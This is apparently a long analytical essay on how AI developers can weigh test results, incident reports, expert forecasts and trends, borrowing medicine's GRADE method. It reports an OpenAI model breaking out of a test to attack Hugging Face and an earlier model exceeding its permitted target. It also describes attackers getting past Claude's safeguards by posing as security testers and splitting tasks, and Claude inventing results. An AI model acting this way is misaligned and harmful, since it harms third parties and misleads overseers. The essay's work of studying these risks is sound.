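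OpenAI reported a zero of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI says that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. If OpenAI ran 100 trials, Astra's real rate could still be as high as 3%. But even a short test would be enough to show that Astra behaves better than Sol in this setting, because a model with Sol's rate would get through ten trials without a failure only about once in 700 tries.

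### Checking tests against deployment

The best way to find out how far to trust a test is to compare its predictions with what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an evaluation that OpenAI researchers built around this comparison.

The researchers take a random sample of recent user conversations with a model already in service. They cut each conversation off just after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions close to those of the real product. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers had not listed, and a fixed procedure estimates how often each known kind occurs. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same procedure on its real conversations to see how accurate the estimates were and whether users ran into any important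 kind of misbehaviour missing from the list.

OpenAI applied this method to about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from a series of models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour, including lying about tool use. The researchers conclude that the method can be a significant improvement on conventional tests for finding new kinds of misbehaviour and estimating how common they are. They say conventional test sets may be too narrow to cover everything people do with a model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that hand-written prompts can be unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests.

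The check after release is the most valuable part because it shows whether the test's prediction was right, as a biopsy does for a scan. A developer that has compared its predictions for several models with their behaviour in real use has a measured error and can allow for it next time, but few safety tests come with such a measurement.

The method works best for behaviours that are common in ordinary conversations. Even if OpenAI had replayed all 1.3 million conversations with a single model, a behaviour that never appeared might still occur about twice in every million. The conversations also come from people who were using an older model, so they will contain few requests for things only the new model can do, though some of its users will ask for them. Replaying one reply at a time leaves out mistakes that build up over many hours of independent work.

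Test results for serious misuse are even harder to check against real use. OpenAI analysed conversations only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and a careful criminal has good reason to refuse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI paper, describes conventional tests as crucial for rare and extreme risks. Developers therefore have less real-world evidence for checking their tests of the harms that capability thresholds exist to prevent than for checking their tests of everyday misbehaviour.

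Outside evaluators are at a disadvantage because they have no private conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll therefore examine whether governments and independent researchers could use public chat data instead. Public chats may not resemble a company's own traffic, and the difference would matter most for uncommon behaviour.

### The case for trusting tests

Despite these weaknesses, there is good reason to give tests a lot of weight, because before release they provide the only direct evidence about the model. Epoch's comparison undermines benchmarks, but it equally supports testing each new model. If two models with equal scores can differ by 17 points in practice, a trial of one is weaker evidence about the other than people might hope.

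Tests also provide evidence quickly. Epoch's second round covered models that were barely a week old, and few kinds of outside evidence arrive that soon. The audit of academic papers shows how far published evaluations lag behind new models. A model's record in use may be the best evidence of all, but it does not exist when the developer decides on the first release.

Other people can repeat a test, change one condition and see what difference it makes. That is how McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger computing budget raises scores in mathematics but does little for software engineering. Much of the best evidence about the flaws in tests comes from other tests, which often also suggest how to fix them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how a score changes with computing time instead of giving one figure, describe their procedure fully, and compare generations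 of models at equal budgets. A simpler precaution is to test several versions of a model, as Anthropic does. It includes versions from different stages of training, some without safeguards, and uses the highest score any of them reached. This makes a miss less likely but produces a few more false alarms.

A pass on a test with a high false-negative rate is still weak evidence, but the developer can often lower that rate, whereas it can seldom resolve the ambiguity in an incident report. If the testers stopped Model M's cyberattack test at 10 million tokens while its score was still climbing, they can run it again with a larger token budget and better tools. If the score then levels off well below the threshold, M's developer has evidence about M that reports about the rival model could not have provided.

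## How reliable is each kind of external evidence?

A developer can rerun its own test, but it can't rerun a study of another company's model or repeat a break-in that has already happened. To decide how much weight to give this evidence, the developer has to know what published research, incident reports, expert views and trends can each establish, and how each has misled people before.

### Published research

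Researchers normally publish which model they tested, how they tested it and what they found, so others can check the work and sometimes repeat it. The main weakness of published research is its age, because a study takes months to design, run and write up, and developers release new models in the meantime.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, helped to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. An earlier model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also beat the median virologist. It was released in February 2024, but SecureBio did not announce the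 results until April 2025, 14 months later.

A trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work used models available in the summer of 2025, and its paper appeared in February 2026, about half a year later. The audit of academic papers described earlier suggests a similar delay. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on its index, so the median paper's gap of nearly 11 points equals around nine months of progress. A newly published finding therefore probably describes the AI of six months to a year ago, and sometimes older AI.

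Whether an old finding still applies depends on what the researchers found. If they showed that an older model had a dangerous ability, a generally stronger model very probably has it too. After Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist, the developer of a stronger model would have needed a specific reason to think its own model could not, such as having removed virology papers from the training data. Better safeguards would not count, because they make an ability harder to access without removing it.

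An older model's failure doesn't set an upper limit on what newer models can do. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed research on whether language models or specialised biological design tools could help people make biological weapons. It found the studies immature, often speculative and limited in their methods, and concluded that the evidence did not support the concerns. Gemini 1.5 Pro had been available for ten months by then, but the virology results weren't published until four months later. The review may have been right about the overall risk, since answering questions about experiments is much easier than making a weapon. But a developer that cited it as evidence that models lacked expert knowledge of virology would have been wrong even on the day it was published.

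Failures are more useful as evidence when researchers know what caused them. If beginners using a chatbot failed in the laboratory because they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might change little, but if they failed because the chatbot gave them bad advice, the next model might be enough. Model M's developer has a trial in which an older model gave people no uplift. The developer should give that trial little weight unless the researchers who ran it can explain why the model didn't help.

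### Incident reports

The intrusion in which attackers automated 80–90% of the work, cited earlier from the international review by Bengio and colleagues, illustrates what an incident report can establish.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and traced to a group it believes is Chinese state-sponsored. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Software around the model then split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, gathered passwords and sorted the stolen data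 by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check what it told them.

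Security researchers quickly raised doubts about Anthropic's announcement. The company had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that let others recognise the same intruder. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical details, and that one researcher dismissed the announcement as marketing. As *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, the omission also meant that other organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them.

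In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else could. The article also raises the possibility that the attackers might have broken into more organisations by ordinary methods, given how few of their attempts succeeded. The evidence for Chinese involvement was partly circumstantial. According to CyberScoop, it included overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups, a nine-to-six working day and no weekend work. An Anthropic official said he could not disclose all of the evidence.

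These doubts apply to some of Anthropic's claims more than others. The company could see its own users' requests, so it was well placed to know that someone had used Claude to attack real targets. The 80–90% figure is weaker because Anthropic estimated it from the speed, number and pattern of requests. Anthropic also suggested that the case probably reflects how attackers use other companies' models, although it admitted it could see only Claude. It had no way to compare the campaign with the same attack carried out without AI.

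Attackers can make up for the low success rate with more attempts, which weakens the objection. If people did only 10–20% of the labour, and Claude's share replaced work they would otherwise have done themselves, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets. It would then have more victims even if each attempt were somewhat less likely to succeed. The time spent checking Claude's false claims would reduce that advantage, but Anthropic did not measure by how much.

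Later evidence supports the central claim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes the same way of working among state services, criminal groups and lone individuals, and this time includes indicators of compromise. In one case, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence stole data through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had reported two months earlier. Google has also found China-linked hackers using AI agents to automate large parts of their intrusions, some of which take less than six hours, according to Morris in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*. Microsoft and Google observe attackers independently, so their findings add far more than another article about Anthropic's would. It is now hard to deny that such campaigns happen, but how much AI adds to them is still uncertain.

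Even an accurate report describes a case that somebody selected. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. A reader who treated them as typical would greatly overestimate how sophisticated the average misuser is. Reports from AI providers also miss some of the more sophisticated attackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* discusses 832 accounts that misused Anthropic's models, 67.3% of which used AI to write malicious software. The law firm warns that more sophisticated attackers may use other providers or open-source models to avoid being watched. Google has already found hackers installing open-source models on cloud networks they had broken into, where AI providers could not monitor them.

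Incident reports also lack a denominator, a count of how many people used the model or tried to misuse it. Suppose a company bans 100 hackers one year and 200 the next, while its users grow from 10 million to 50 million. Bans have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 4 per million users. The company may also have banned more hackers because it hired more investigators. Ziosi and colleagues find that usage data are too limited to settle such questions, since researchers often have to reconstruct usage from surveys and voluntary reports. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database also rely on voluntary reports and don't share a common format, so nobody can simply add them together.

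The lack of a denominator matters most when no incidents are reported. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026, and it credits its safeguards. This is mildly reassuring, but like a clean run of test trials, it means little unless we know how many people tried and how often Anthropic would have caught them. Anthropic knows more about both than outsiders do, but its report does not give a detection rate.

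### Expert views

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports the most informative study of experts' views on AI and biological risk. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict.

The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the 46 experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

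Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again under 13 hypothetical scenarios in which AI reached some level of ability by early 2026. The median expert's answers included these:

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
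| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to test existing models, and found that o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Models could probably also do another of the hypothetical tasks, which was to give strong answers to long questions about making biological weapons.

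The two findings together don't show that the experts now put the risk at 1.5%. An expert told to imagine much faster progress by 2026 may also imagine better AI of every kind, more users and weaker control, and raise the estimate for all of those reasons. The institute planned to question the same people again, which would show whether they changed their estimates as they had predicted.

A later study gives some reason to doubt it. After August 2025, when the virology result was already public, the institute asked another group of 77 people to estimate nearly the same risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the people were different and the question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Still, either many of them did not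 know about the result, or they thought it mattered much less than the first group had expected.

The estimates also seem to depend heavily on the question asked. The first group thought the risk would be five times higher if AI matched virologists on a written test. The second group put the risk at 0.7%, a little over twice its original figure, if a trial showed that AI raised beginners' success in the laboratory from 5% to 25%. Laboratory success is much closer to making a virus than written answers are, so one would expect the trial result to raise the estimate more.

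Checking figures like these directly takes a long time. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A quiet decade would therefore barely favour the lower estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that AI risk models in general are hard to validate because there is little data on harms AI has caused. For biological weapons, the absence of recent attacks still limits how high the current risk can plausibly be.

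Researchers can check experts' shorter-term forecasts, as Parry and colleagues did with the laboratory trial mentioned above. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to rebuilding a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The table gives the median forecast of how many would complete all three tasks.

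| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual difference was about one person and was not statistically significant, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from AI. Even so, most forecasters had expected AI to help considerably more than it did. The virologists were furthest off. Much of their error came from predicting that 30% of beginners would succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it is to learn. Forecasters also expected too much from AI in a trial of experienced software developers by the evaluator METR.

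These results suggest that experts make two opposite mistakes. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match specialists on a written test, and they expected it to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did. A developer that asks a panel only whether a model is dangerous can't tell which mistake affects the answer. It would learn more by asking separately how the model will score, how much a model with that score will help a real user, and how many such users there are.

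It is less clear whom to ask for forecasts. Superforecasters came closest to the trial's results, though the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger test by the Forecasting Research Institute, which gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. By mid-2025 the institute could check their answers to 38 questions, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Subject knowledge alone doesn't seem to make people better forecasters, but the evidence is too thin to justify replacing specialists with superforecasters.

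A survey's reliability also depends on who agrees to take part. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* criticises an earlier survey whose few participants had not finished their education and had been chosen from people already worried about human extinction. The paper calls the Forecasting Research Institute's sample far less biased, although the institute still recruited some people through workshops on the same risk. A developer's own staff, such as those Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, know the model better than outsiders but work for the company that wants to release it.

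Medians hide a lot of disagreement. In the second study, the middle half of the forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When 65 of the participants answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing each other's forecasts, the range was much narrower and the median had fallen to 0.2%. Of these participants, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Some of this agreement came from new evidence, but people may also move closer together just because they have seen each other's answers.

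### Trends

A trend forecast assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace. It is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about AI, which has often lagged behind events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's forecasts for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed the 2026 forecast soon after the survey closed.

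Trend lines can also underestimate progress. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. At the usual pace, a five-point gain takes about four months.

Jumps of this size matter to a developer close to a threshold. Suppose its best model is five points below the threshold, and it expects to cross in four months and finish its safeguards in three. If its next model gains five points at once, it will reach the threshold as soon as that model is ready, possibly well before the safeguards are. Model M's developer faces the same problem, since the trend has its models crossing the threshold "within months". That forecast describes the average pace, and individual models land above or below the trend line. The developer could allow for this by measuring how far past models fell from the line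 and planning for one of the larger gaps.

The forecast also depends on the period used to estimate the trend. If a threshold is 21 points away, an analyst who expects 14 points a year will predict a crossing in 18 months, while one who gives more weight to a recent burst and expects 21 points a year will predict it in 12. A public trend also leaves out any stronger models that companies have built but not released, so it can make the field's progress appear later than it was.

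Analysts make the opposite error when they treat a trend in scores as a trend in danger. By the summer of 2025, models were beating most virologists on a written test, yet in a laboratory trial, beginners who used models from that period did no better than those without AI. After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if someone repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may prove too low, as many forecasts of test scores have. But to estimate harm from rising scores, a developer also needs evidence about practical results.

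### Typical errors and repeated evidence

The table lists the most common errors so far, though a particular study or report can err in the other direction.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | What a particular model could do under known conditions | Understates what current models can do, because the models tested are older |
| Incident reports | That real people have done harm with AI | Miss many cases, and make the known ones look more typical than they are |
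| Expert views | An overall judgement that includes factors nobody has measured | Underestimate how fast scores rise, and have overestimated practical help to beginners |
| Trends | Roughly when models will reach a given score | Give too little warning of sudden jumps, and overstate danger if scores don't carry over to real tasks |

Several of these sources may repeat one original. The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports, including the two articles quoted above, under its entry for the 2025 espionage campaign. Critics raised useful questions, but nearly everything known about the attack itself, including the international review's 80–90% figure, came from Anthropic's investigation. A developer that counted all 34 reports as separate evidence would greatly overstate how much it knew.

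The biology evidence also overlaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's first study is available as a paper, a newsletter post and a memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, and TIME reported it under a headline about pandemics becoming five times more likely. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-authored the study and led the tests showing that models had already matched the virologists, so the study's most striking finding and SecureBio's announcement rest on the same test. A separate report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, draws on a forecasting survey that the institute helped to run. A reader would need to know whether the same people took part in both before treating the report as independent evidence.

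Developers can often trace this kind of overlap by asking where each claim came from. Model M's developer could ask its panel members what they had read about the two intrusions, and how worried they would be if those reports turned out to be wrong. If most of their worry disappeared, the panel would add little evidence beyond the reports.

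## Can medicine's methods for grading evidence be used for AI?

Doctors often weigh a similar mixture of evidence. A specialist deciding whether to prescribe a drug may have a trial in younger patients, a few case reports, laboratory results and a colleague's opinion, and these may conflict. Medical researchers have spent decades working out how far to trust each kind of evidence, and part of what they learned applies to AI.

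Medicine's best-known early method for grading evidence was the evidence pyramid. Textbooks put expert opinion and reports of single cases at the bottom. The next level is studies that compare patients who happened to receive a treatment with patients who did not, followed by randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, are at the top. When two kinds of evidence disagree, the reader relies on the higher one.

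The evidence pyramid is easy to teach, but it ranks studies by type alone. It places a trial that lost track of half its patients above a careful study of 100,000 medical records. In AI, it would place a controlled trial of a two-year-old chatbot above a thoroughly documented attack using a current model.

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), now medicine's standard method for grading evidence, uses the type of study only as a starting point. Its developers published so many papers over 20 years that the guidance became outdated and poorly organised, as Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) concede in *Why Core GRADE is needed*. They have since condensed the essentials into a seven-part series.

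### How GRADE works

Reviewers first define their question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For Model M, the population is people who might try to break into computer networks, and the intervention is access to M with the tools a real attacker would add. The comparison is what those people would use without M, and the outcome is damaging break-ins.

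It is easy to choose the wrong comparison. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Seven of them began giving patients an inferior control treatment after an earlier trial had shown that a better one existed, and drug companies were the main funders of all seven. A new drug looks better when compared with an outdated one. Similarly, M will look more dangerous if testers compare its users with people who have only a search engine, even though rival models are already on sale. But if each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, every release can look harmless while the total help available to attackers keeps growing.

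Reviewers then give the evidence a starting level. GRADE's four levels are high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means that reviewers are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate. In *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), randomised trials start at high and other comparative studies start at low. A series of cases with no comparison group nearly always ends up at very low, because reviewers can't tell what would have happened to the patients without the treatment.

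The one exception is harms that hardly ever happen to people who have not had the treatment. Researchers who followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy found serious bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. They needed no control group, because these injuries are very rare in any given month among people who have not had the procedure. Incidents in which an AI system itself breaks out of a test and attacks someone, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, cannot happen without AI, so a single well-documented one can be strong evidence that AI caused the harm. Even a well-documented incident like the 2025 espionage campaign may be only weak evidence of this, because spies were breaking into networks long before they had language models.

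There are five reasons to lower the starting level.

Risk of bias means that flaws in how researchers ran a study may have distorted its result. When careful and careless studies disagree, reviewers use the careful ones instead of averaging them all. For example, a review of steroids for pneumonia used only the careful trials, which found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by one day, and left out the weaker trials, which found 4.4 days. AI developers could likewise rely on a test with heavy elicitation when a hasty one gives a different score.

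The direction of the bias matters too. In trials that added the malaria drug primaquine to patients' treatment, doctors who knew who was taking it would have been quicker to blame symptoms on it. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so reviewers saw no reason to lower the rating of the evidence. Weak elicitation biases scores downwards, so it is a good reason to doubt a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities but hardly any reason to doubt a high one.

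Inconsistency means unexplained differences between studies' results. Differences with a known cause are less of a problem. For example, McFadyen and colleagues got uneven gains from larger computing budgets, probably because testers already allowed large budgets in software engineering.

Indirectness is the most useful of the five for AI. Evidence is indirect when it concerns a different population, intervention, comparison or outcome from those in question. During the COVID-19 pandemic, randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. After the omicron variant spread, laboratory work showed that the antibodies had largely stopped neutralising the virus. No trial had tested them against the new variant. The organisation's panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly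 recommended against the drugs. An uplift trial of last year's model is similarly indirect evidence about a newer model, though the newer model is likely to give more help than the one tested.

Evidence can also be indirect because of the outcome it measures. In patients with severe kidney disease, disturbed levels of calcium and phosphate can lead to broken bones. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating of a study that measured only those levels by two steps when it is used as evidence about fractures. They might lower the rating of a bone density study by only one step, because bone density predicts fractures better. Similarly, a written virology test and a trial of whether beginners can do the laboratory work are both indirect evidence about biological attacks, but the trial is less indirect.

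Whether a study is indirect can depend on who is reading it. Researchers in Norway, Poland and Sweden assigned more than 84,000 people to be invited for a colonoscopy or not. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, but many of those invited never went. The researchers estimated that, in Norway, having the procedure cut the risk by 45%. An official planning a screening programme needs the first figure, and a patient deciding whether to go needs the second. Similarly, an official asking what will happen when everyone can use Model M needs the average effect of access, while an analyst worried about one determined group needs the effect on people who use it persistently and well. A trial would understate that effect if many participants made little effort.

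Imprecision means there are too few cases to estimate the size of an effect precisely. Evidence from very small trials of treatments for rare diseases may drop two levels for this reason alone.

Publication bias means that the missing studies differ from the published ones. American regulators had records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them, about half, to be positive. All but one of these were published. Of the remaining trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as though they had been positive. So 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, seemed to favour the drugs. Most outsiders see only the test results and incidents that AI developers choose to publish, and they have no register of planned tests to show them what is missing.

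Reviewers can also raise a rating, for example when the effect is so large that an unnoticed difference between the groups is unlikely to explain it. Guyatt and colleagues suggest raising it one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Babies who slept on their fronts, for example, had about four and a half times the odds of sudden infant death, enough to raise the rating one level.

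A steady relation between dose and effect can strengthen medical evidence, but it can also mislead. Studies once linked heavier coffee drinking to more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. If recorded cyberattacks rose with each stronger generation of models, that would also look like a dose and its effect. But the number of AI users and companies' efforts to detect attacks would have grown over the same years.

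*Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* uses the fuller version of GRADE, which has a third reason for rating evidence up. It applies when a study finds an effect even though every plausible bias would have hidden it. A test result would qualify if a model beat specialists despite a small computing budget.

Reviewers rate the evidence first and then decide what to recommend, a separate step covered in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). Two panels can agree that the evidence is poor and still make different recommendations because they weigh the benefits, harms and costs differently. Poor evidence also doesn't always lead to a cautious recommendation. The panel that rejected the antibody drugs recommended strongly against them, although no trial had tested them against the new variant.

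### Grading the evidence on Model M

The table applies GRADE to the question of whether Model M would give attackers serious help they would otherwise lack. GRADE has no starting level for a test of one AI model, so the table borrows its treatment of tools that identify a hidden condition. For example, *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment* starts studies of such a tool's accuracy at high certainty. This starting level is generous to M's developer, which has a test result but no study of how accurate the test is.

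| Evidence | Starts at | Reasons to rate down | Ends at | Direct about M? | Direct about harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's own test, below the threshold | High | Testers may not have drawn out M's full ability (bias); exercises stand in for real attacks (indirectness) | Low | Yes | No |
| Two intrusions linked to a rival model | Low | No comparison with attacks without AI (bias); a different model (indirectness); only two cases (imprecision) | Very low | No | Yes |
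| A worried expert panel | No level of its own | Depends on what the experts relied on, which may be the same two intrusions | Very low | Unclear | Unclear |
| A trend that crosses the threshold within months | Low | Other models, and scores instead of attacks (indirectness) | Very low | No | No |
| A controlled trial of an older model, with no uplift | High | A model that may be far weaker than M (two levels for indirectness) | Low | No | Partly: real people, but set tasks |

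Another assessor could rate several of these one level higher or lower. GRADE reviewers also disagree about how many flaws make a study unreliable. In three reviews that Guyatt and colleagues describe, one team judged a study unreliable if it had one serious flaw, another if it had two of seven possible flaws, and a third if it had three of eight. The method's advantage is that a regulator who disagrees with a rating can see which judgement to dispute.

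The last two columns matter more than the ratings. The developer tested the right model, but on exercises rather than real break-ins. The intrusions were real break-ins, but the attackers used a different model. Each kind of evidence is direct in one respect and indirect in the other, so neither outranks the other simply because of its type. How much to discount each depends on checkable facts. The test would be discounted less if earlier scores had predicted what attackers achieved, and the intrusions would be discounted less if M could do what the rival did in them.

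A developer that looked only at the ratings might release M, because the two higher-rated items are the reassuring ones. But weak elicitation in one and the use of an older model in the other would both make M look less capable than it is, so combining them doesn't cancel the error. The intrusions would make M look more capable than it is if the attackers would have got in anyway.

The developer can also use the reasons for each rating to decide what work to do next. It can rerun the test with better elicitation, which could raise the test's rating to moderate. It can also rebuild the steps of the two intrusions as exercises and see whether M completes them, which would make the test a better guide to harm. The old trial did not test M, and further work on it can't change that.

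*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ranks types of evidence as part of a proposal to grade companies' safety policies from A to F on seven criteria. One criterion is whether there is good reason to think that a policy would keep risks acceptable. As support for this, the paper rates expert opinion below empirical evidence, such as controlled experiments and case studies, because experts might be biased even when they agree. That is a fair reason to give Model M's panel less weight. But the ranking doesn't help with the conflict between M's test and the intrusions, because both are empirical evidence.

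### Few trials and fast-moving models

GRADE was built for treatments that researchers can test on volunteers. Researchers can't give a new model to a randomly chosen half of the world's criminals and measure the harm. Trials of safer substitutes exist but are few, so nearly all evidence about severe AI risks will be rated low or very low, as in the table. Ratings this uniform do little to separate good evidence from bad.

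Medical panels have faced this problem and have a partial answer. Guyatt and colleagues complain that panels sometimes report "no evidence" when they mean no direct evidence. For example, a panel on treating children may ignore good trials in adults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, panels based some recommendations on trials in patients who had severe lung failure from other causes. One study of recommendations that panels had labelled as expert opinion found that most rested on indirect evidence. Indirect evidence can mislead, as it did in the early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, but Guyatt and colleagues still consider even very low certainty evidence better than none. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that knows of two intrusions involving a similar model shouldn't write "no evidence of harm", though this rule doesn't make the four levels of certainty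 any finer.

A harder problem is that published studies lag far behind new models. Makers of diabetes monitors also replace their products quickly, and review panels either exclude studies of obsolete devices or give them a lower rating. Neither choice produces evidence about the newest device. The reversal on antibody drugs is a better precedent, because the panel acted on laboratory results without waiting for new trials. Reviewers of AI risk could likewise downgrade an old trial as soon as tests showed that a new model was much stronger.

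Software may speed up the rating of evidence. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies fixed rules to each of GRADE's categories while people oversee the result. The GRADE group was still testing a first version at the time. Even a perfect tool would save only the reviewers' time, and most of the delay comes from running and publishing the studies.

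### The dispute over evidence-based policy

A more political objection is that demanding good evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this case about government regulation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They mix recent calls for evidence before AI regulation with older statements about tobacco and climate change and ask readers to guess which is which. In 1965, a cancer doctor speaking about smoking told the US Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

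Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Past evidence may also be a poor guide to a new kind of disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine missions before it was destroyed in 1986. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

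There are reasonable arguments for the opposing view. In a 2024 article quoted by Casper and colleagues, 17 researchers argued that the evidence of risk behind any highly committal policy should meet a high standard. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep their existing rules until they know how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. A rule against a danger that doesn't exist may deny people a useful tool and take up officials' attention while a better-documented harm, such as AI-assisted fraud, continues.

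Casper and colleagues reply that five of the 17 had undisclosed links to companies that regulation might affect. In GRADE's terms, that is a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues' more useful reply is to divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a system, and process rules govern how the developer works, for example by requiring it to register models, publish risk assessments or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had made incident reporting compulsory. California and New York have since passed laws that require it.

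The two sides are fairly close on this point. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 17 researchers also wanted a registry, testing and incident reports, though without specifying what regulators should do. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since asked governments to require more disclosure from companies and to protect independent researchers from legal threats. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should come before a ban or a delay.

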